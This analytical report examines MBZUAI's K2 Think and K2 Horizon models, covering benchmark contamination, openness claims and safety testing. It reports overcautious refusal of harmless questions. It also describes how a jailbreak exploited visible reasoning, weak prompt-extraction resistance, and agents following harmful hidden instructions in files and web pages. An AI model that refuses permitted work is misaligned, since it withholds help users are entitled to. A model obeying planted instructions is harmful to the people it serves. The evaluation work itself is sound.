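The institute's next reasoning model addressed two of the lab's objections. MBZUAI's 27 January announcement, *K2 Think V2* (2026), describes a 70-billion-parameter model built on the institute's own K2-V2, which had already come close to the original K2 Think's performance before the extra reasoning training. For that training, the team filtered its Guru dataset again and removed questions that appeared in the main evaluation tests. MBZUAI calls the selected data "fully decontaminated" and lists decontamination among the improvements to the older dataset, but doesn't mention the SRI Lab.

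The Institute of Foundation Models' model card, *K2 Think V2*, lists 90.42 percent on AIME 2025 and 84.79 on HMMT 2025. These scores are also for single attempts, averaged over 16 runs. The full K2 Think system scored 81.24 and 73.75, so the new model beats it by a wide margin without needing best-of-3. It also beats the scores the team recorded for GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1 in September 2025, though the lab had called those scores too low.

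This is better evidence of skill at mathematics than anything the team published for the first K2 Think. It doesn't support the earlier claim, because the new model has more than twice as many parameters. The decontamination statement covers the reinforcement learning data but not the web text used to train the base model, which could include contest problems from early 2025. Scores outside mathematics improved little. GPQA-Diamond rose from 71.08 to 72.98, and Humanity's Last Exam fell from 9.95 to 9.5.

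Artificial Analysis independently tested K2 Think V2 and, according to MBZUAI, scored it four points above K2-V2 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of many tests. Most of that gain came from two areas. The hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer correctly, fell from 89 to 52 percent. The score for reasoning over long documents rose from 33 to 53 percent. MBZUAI cited both its own tests and Artificial Analysis's when it called K2 Think V2 the strongest fully open reasoning model, a narrower claim than those it had made for the first K2 Think.

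### K2 Horizon

K2 Think's selling point was its small size, but K2 Horizon's flagship model has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. When the model was released on 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it 47 points on the Intelligence Index, 30 more than its predecessor, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The firm called it relatively strong on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with tools.

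The index changes often, so scores can be compared fairly only within one version. Raschka (2026) points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that a difference between versions may reflect new tests as much as new models. K2 Horizon scored 47 on version 4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced on 6 August and replaced with version 4.2 the day after K2 Horizon came out. The firm's current page for the model lists the tests used in version 4.3 and gives a score of 31, which is lower because the tests are harder.

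| Model | Total parameters | Index version 4.1.1 | Index version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | undisclosed | 66 | 53 |
| Meta Muse Spark 1.3 | undisclosed | 62 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 53 | 36 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | undisclosed | 52 | 38 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 52 | – |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 375 billion | 47 | 31 |

On either version, K2 Horizon is about 20 points behind the leader. Artificial Analysis published Fable 5.1's score of 66 two days before K2 Horizon's release. When it announced version 4.3, the firm scored GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53, and the best open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, above 42.

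The most awkward comparison for MBZUAI is with Qwen3.8 27B, from Alibaba, which also made the base model for K2 Think. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reported the Qwen model's score of 52 in August and called it "truly astonishing". It outscores much larger models, including K2 Horizon, which has 14 times as many total parameters. The Qwen model and K2 Horizon do a similar amount of computation per token, but the Qwen model needs far less memory.

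Liu and colleagues write that the 375-billion-parameter flagship is the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most agentic and coding tests. Among the five open-weight models in their comparison, it ranks first or second on eight of the twelve tests. Those five don't include Qwen3.8 27B, which is compared only with K2 Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model. Qwen3.8 27B beats that model on seven of nine measures and ties on another. The two comparisons together show that it also beats the flagship on six of those nine, including customer-service tasks (48.0 against 34.0) and work in a computer terminal (79.8 against 70.2). The flagship does better at recalling facts, at avoiding false ones and on a set of research-level physics problems. MBZUAI's launch claim of "top-tier performance in every size class" is hard to defend at 32 billion parameters.

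The team changed how it tests rivals. According to the card for a compressed version of the flagship, IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, rivals' scores come from Artificial Analysis where the firm has published them, and from the team's own tests otherwise. Liu and colleagues also label the effort setting of many rivals, but they still compare models at unequal settings. They note that both mid-sized K2 Horizon models outperform GPT-5.6 Luna on the customer-service and terminal tests. In that comparison, the K2 models ran at high effort and Luna at medium. In the paper's other comparison, Luna at maximum effort beats both K2 models on both tests.

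The evidence is stronger for K2 Horizon's small models. Liu and colleagues compare the 7-billion-parameter model with three open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. It ranks first on seven of the eleven tests for which they give rivals' scores, and second on the other four. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, it scores 72.4 percent, and the next best model scores 50.8 percent.

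It also scores 90.7 on AIME 2025 without a planner or judge, more than nine points above the full K2 Think system. However, it could use up to 500,000 tokens per answer, compared with 64,000 for K2 Think. On AIME 2026, IBM's Granite 4.2 8B scores 90.6 and the K2 model scores 90.2. Small models from several developers can now match the performance MBZUAI claimed for K2 Think in 2025, at least on this kind of contest.

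## How open the models are and how well their safeguards hold

MBZUAI promoted K2 Think for its openness as well as its scores. In the launch announcement, MBZUAI contrasted the model with those that are only open-weight and called it "fully open source", from the training data to the software for running it. MBZUAI said researchers could study, reproduce and extend every step of how the model learned to reason. Xing said the release would usher in "a new era of cost-effective, reproducible and accountable AI".

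### What the K2 Think team released

The team released most of what it had made itself. Anyone can download the trained weights, the code for supervised fine-tuning, and the code for planning and best-of-3. Both training sets, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled and Guru, are public. Cheng and colleagues also name the public software library they built on for reinforcement learning. Another group could use these materials to attempt both phases of training again. The SRI Lab used the public data to find the contamination, which would have been much harder to detect if the team had kept its training sets private.

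The largest gap in K2 Think's openness is its base model, Qwen2.5. Alibaba didn't publish the model's pre-training data, so outsiders can't search it for test questions. In *K2-V2*, the institute later reported that reinforcement learning results vary widely between studies, which its researchers think is likely due to unseen differences in the base models' training data. K2 Think's developers can therefore show how much their recipe improved Qwen2.5, but not how much that improvement depended on what Qwen2.5 had already seen.

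The other gap is the identity of the outside model that writes the plans and judges the answers. The published code, *K2-Think-Inference*, uses one model for both, but the team left its name blank and told users to choose their own. The instructions mention Qwen3-235B only as an example. Readers can therefore reproduce the procedure but not the exact system behind the published scores.

The code shows that the outside model first checks whether a question is hard or needs information from the internet, and writes a plan only if so. When it compares answers, it receives only the final answers, without the reasoning, unless K2 Think failed to finish an answer.

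LLM360 had released the data, code and checkpoints for K2-65B from the start of training. By that standard, K2 Think was an open-weight model with unusually open further training. MBZUAI (2026) came close to conceding this in a January press release for K2 Think V2, where it called the new model the first version "to be open from end-to-end" and described the earlier ones as "open and widely accessible". The latter phrase describes the first K2 Think more fairly than "fully open source" does.

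In a separate argument for openness, Cheng and colleagues said that publishing a model's weights eventually stops being useful, because fewer institutions can run models as they grow. They therefore put the whole system on a public website, which gives more people access but doesn't let them inspect the system as they could inspect published data.

Xing's word "accountable" is harder to justify than "reproducible". The terms of use in Cheng and colleagues' model card make users "solely responsible" for what they do with K2 Think, and the developers accept no liability. Such terms are common for free software, but they oblige no one to fix the faults that openness helps outsiders find.

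### Openness in K2 Think V2 and K2 Horizon

K2 Think V2 closes both gaps because it is built on MBZUAI's own K2-V2 and its published scores don't depend on a planner or judge. In the K2-V2 announcement, MBZUAI uses "360-open" to mean much the same as "fully open", except that developers may describe exactly what the pre-training text contains and how they selected it instead of releasing it. In *K2-V2*, however, the institute says it released the complete training data, including about 12 trillion tokens for pre-training.

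MBZUAI also published the code, the revised Guru dataset and the main settings for the later reasoning training. The team ran about 200 steps of reinforcement learning with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, then 50 more with a limit of 64,000.

MBZUAI also calls the model "fully sovereign" because it uses only data that the institute curated, but some of that data came from outside models and datasets. Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral, generated about 950 billion words of questions and answers for K2-V2's pre-training. Some of the science questions in the revised Guru came from an Nvidia dataset. Outsiders can inspect this material, so it doesn't make the model less open, but the project was less independent than "sovereign" suggests.

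Outside ratings mostly support the claim of openness. According to MBZUAI, K2 Think V2 tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's Openness Index with K2-V2 and Olmo 3, a model from the US-based Allen Institute for AI. The European Open Source AI Index, which the Dutch Research Council supports, links to the weights, training code and data for both the base and final models. Its assessment of the documentation is less favourable. The entry cites a blog post but no paper, notes only "some information" about the data, and describes the dataset licences as "complicated". Unclear licences can stop a company from reusing published data.

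For K2 Horizon, Liu and colleagues released 380 checkpoints from six models, compared with 140 for K2-65B, along with logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. They pre-trained four of the models on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, so researchers can study the effects of size and design separately from those of data. The headline of Combs's (2026) article in *The National*, "UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models", repeated the university's emphasis on openness. The K2 Horizon flagship has more than twice as many parameters as BLOOM, a fully open model from 2022, but uses far fewer for each token than BLOOM does.

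The most unusual part of the release is its pipelines, the programs that collected, filtered and generated the training data. Developers rarely publish these, and they matter here because language models wrote about 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training text. But Liu and colleagues list only pre-training datasets, totaling 21.6 terabytes, and say researchers can use the pipelines to regenerate the data for later stages. When a language model writes the data, a second run is unlikely to produce the same text, so outsiders could repeat the method but not search the original text for test questions. K2-V2's release was better in this respect because it included the datasets for its later stages.

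### The first K2 Think's safety tests

Openness makes safety testing before release more important, because developers can repair their own website but can't recall copies of the weights. Cheng and colleagues tested K2 Think by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model behave unsafely. They took 100 cases from each of 23 public tests and scored the responses from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer behavior. They then averaged the results in four areas:

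- Conversational robustness, or staying safe over several turns of dialogue: 0.89
- Refusal of high-risk content: 0.83
- Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards: 0.72
- Cybersecurity and data protection: 0.56

K2 Think scored 0.75 overall, and counting all 23 tests equally gives the same result. Its scores varied widely between tests. It scored 0.99 on one dialogue test and at least 0.95 on four of the seven tests of high-risk content, but only 0.49 on physical safety and 0.47 on refusing to assist with cyberattacks. With 100 cases, the cyberattack score could easily be off by 0.10, but even 0.57 would be poor.

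The lowest score, 0.35, was for prompt extraction, in which a user tries to make the model reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it in advance. The team published a system prompt with K2 Think's inference code, so this weakness matters mainly to companies that add confidential instructions of their own. The institute later said in *K2-V2* that it doesn't conceal system prompts and hadn't trained that model to protect them, and acknowledged that this made the model less suitable for some commercial uses.

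The team deserves credit for publishing these weaknesses in the technical report at launch and putting the four averages on the model card, although the launch announcement didn't mention safety. Cheng and colleagues called the overall result "a solid baseline" and said they were working on the weak areas. They didn't state a minimum score for release, so readers can't tell what result would have led them to delay the release.

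### Should users see the model's reasoning?

The security firm Adversa AI said it got past K2 Think's safeguards within hours of the launch, and it blamed the model's visible reasoning (Çıtak, 2025, *UAE's new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release*).

SecurityWeek's *UAE's K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features* quotes Adversa's co-founder, Alex Polyakov, at length but includes no response from MBZUAI. Polyakov argued that developers must choose between transparent AI that is easy to attack and secure AI that is hard to trust, and concluded that explainability and security "may be fundamentally incompatible".

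Showing the reasoning lets a user check a long calculation for the step where it went wrong, and lets a researcher see whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess. SecurityWeek notes that rules and guidelines in Europe and the United States encourage developers to make AI decisions explainable. But an attacker can use the same reasoning text to learn how the safeguards work.

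One successful attack doesn't prove that transparent reasoning and strong safeguards are incompatible. Polyakov said that most mainstream chatbots give users only brief explanations that omit the details of their safety rules, and Adversa didn't suggest that its attack would necessarily work on other models. Brief explanations are a reasonable compromise for a public website, though they give auditors less to examine. They offer little protection for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the download can read all of its output, so its safeguards need to work even when attackers can see the reasoning.

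The institute's own research gives both sides some support. *K2-V2* assesses the model's reasoning separately from its final answers and reports that the two often differed in safety. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret, but it sometimes wrote the password in its reasoning while checking whether the user had supplied it, even when the final answer was correct. Hiding the reasoning would have prevented that leak, but it would also have hidden the flaw from outside researchers. In the K2-V2 announcement, MBZUAI said that safety mechanisms often work as filters on the final output, and called this "both a transparency win and a safety challenge" for open-weight models.

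### K2-V2 and K2 Think V2

K2-V2 was safer overall than the first K2 Think. The institute ran both models on 58 tests under the same conditions, and K2-V2 did better in every category. On a larger set of 72 tests, it responded as the testers wanted 86.4 percent of the time. Its main weakness was refusing harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a computer program. It scored only 0.11 on OR-Bench, a test made up of harmless questions that sound dangerous, though MBZUAI said in its announcement that the model "sometimes" refused such questions.

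For K2 Think V2, MBZUAI reported safety rates of 98.2 percent for content and public safety, 98.0 percent for truthfulness and 97.3 percent for bias and toxicity. The rate for data and infrastructure was 83 percent, and MBZUAI rated that risk "Critical". The same announcement described performance on the weaker tests as satisfactory and said the model could do better on physical safety and on preventing leaks of personal information. MBZUAI released the model without explaining what the "Critical" rating meant for users.

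These results can't be compared directly with the first version's because MBZUAI replaced all four categories, though its model card still uses the name "Safety-4". The table shows where each subject appears, with all scores in percent.

| Subject | Category in K2 Think | Category in K2 Think V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or criminal content | High-risk content (83) | Content and public safety (98.2) |
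| Physical safety | High-risk content (83) | Data and infrastructure (83) |
| Personal information | Cybersecurity and data protection (56) | Data and infrastructure (83) |
| Help with cyberattacks | Cybersecurity and data protection (56) | No category of its own |
| Jailbreaks | Jailbreak resistance (72) | No category of its own |
| Long conversations | Conversational robustness (89) | No category of its own |
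| Misinformation | No category of its own | Truthfulness and reliability (98.0) |

The data protection scores of 56 and 83 percent are therefore not comparable. The old category included cyberattacks and prompt extraction, the first model's two weakest subjects apart from certain jailbreaks, while the new one combines privacy with physical safety. The missing jailbreak category also matters, because a model can refuse nearly every plain request for harmful content and still comply when someone disguises the request.

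MBZUAI separately reported that K2 Think V2 refused 89.5 percent of requests to write exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. It called this an improvement of more than 66 percent on previous releases but didn't give the earlier score. The first K2 Think's score of 47 percent on cyberattack assistance doesn't seem to be the baseline, since a rise from 47 to 89.5 would be about 43 percentage points, or 90 percent in relative terms. The new model is probably better at refusing such requests, but the published figures don't show by how much.

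### K2 Horizon as a chatbot

Liu and colleagues tested K2 Horizon much more thoroughly. They gave K2 Horizon, K2-V2 and models from other developers the same 88 sets of chat questions, more than 16,000 questions in all, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra grade the answers. Because they tested every model under the same conditions, these comparisons are more reliable than those between the two versions of K2 Think.

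The K2 Horizon flagship and K2-V2 both scored 0.901 overall. K2 Horizon answered more of the harmless questions, scoring 0.800 compared with K2-V2's 0.637, though it still refused about half of the hardest ones. It was weaker against jailbreaks (0.918 compared with 0.967) and in cybersecurity and privacy (0.828 compared with 0.911). K2-V2 had scored 0.864 overall in the institute's earlier evaluation, which used a different set of tests.

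K2 Horizon scored 0.76 on the cyberattack test, up from 0.47 for the first K2 Think. The team used a larger sample this time, and grading differences could explain some of the gain, but the gap is wide enough to suggest real progress. Liu and colleagues still list cyberattacks among the flagship's four main weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on questions about the UAE, including harmful requests involving government bodies and members of the royal family. K2 Horizon refused 99.5 percent of these requests, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each refused 96 percent. They suggest that the other models missed some dangers because they lacked regional context. That may be right, but refusal rates alone don't show whether the extra refusals prevented harm or were overcautious. K2 Horizon declined 12 percent of a separate set of controversial questions about the country, compared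 with 29.5 percent for K2-V2.

The chat graders looked only at final answers, so a response could pass even if its reasoning contained something unsafe. The scores therefore don't settle the dispute over visible reasoning.

### K2 Horizon as an agent

The results are much worse when K2 Horizon acts as an agent with access to a browser, files and other tools. The team ran 254 malicious tasks and 57 harmless ones in isolated test environments. In the table, "no usable help" means the agent gave the attacker at most general information. "Hidden instructions" are harmful commands placed in a web page, file or other material that the agent reads while doing a legitimate job.

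| Result, in percent | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable help, all malicious tasks | 58.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 58.7 |
| No usable help, hidden instructions | 37.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Full refusal, hidden instructions | 2.5 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 86.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

K2 Horizon gave usable help in about 40 percent of malicious tasks. It fully refused the hidden instructions in only one of 40 cases. That sample is small, and K2 Horizon differed from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek by only one task in preventing usable help, so it isn't clearly worse than those two on this measure. All four models did badly. K2 Horizon trailed GLM-5.2 most on malicious tasks involving files, refusing 30 percent of them compared with GLM-5.2's 85 percent.

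Liu and colleagues call the problem "shallow safety". K2 Horizon detects openly worded harmful requests but often fails to detect harmful actions that aren't described as harmful. Making the model larger doesn't solve this. The 32-billion-parameter model did about as well as the flagship on malicious tasks, though partly because it was less capable of completing tasks in general.

Even these scores may be too favorable, since no attacker adapted to the models' defenses. The tests also didn't cover requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Liu and colleagues recommend that a person approve important actions and that users restrict the agent's access to files and code. They designed the models for agentic work, but they conclude that their results don't support unattended use of any model in the series, especially with untrusted content.
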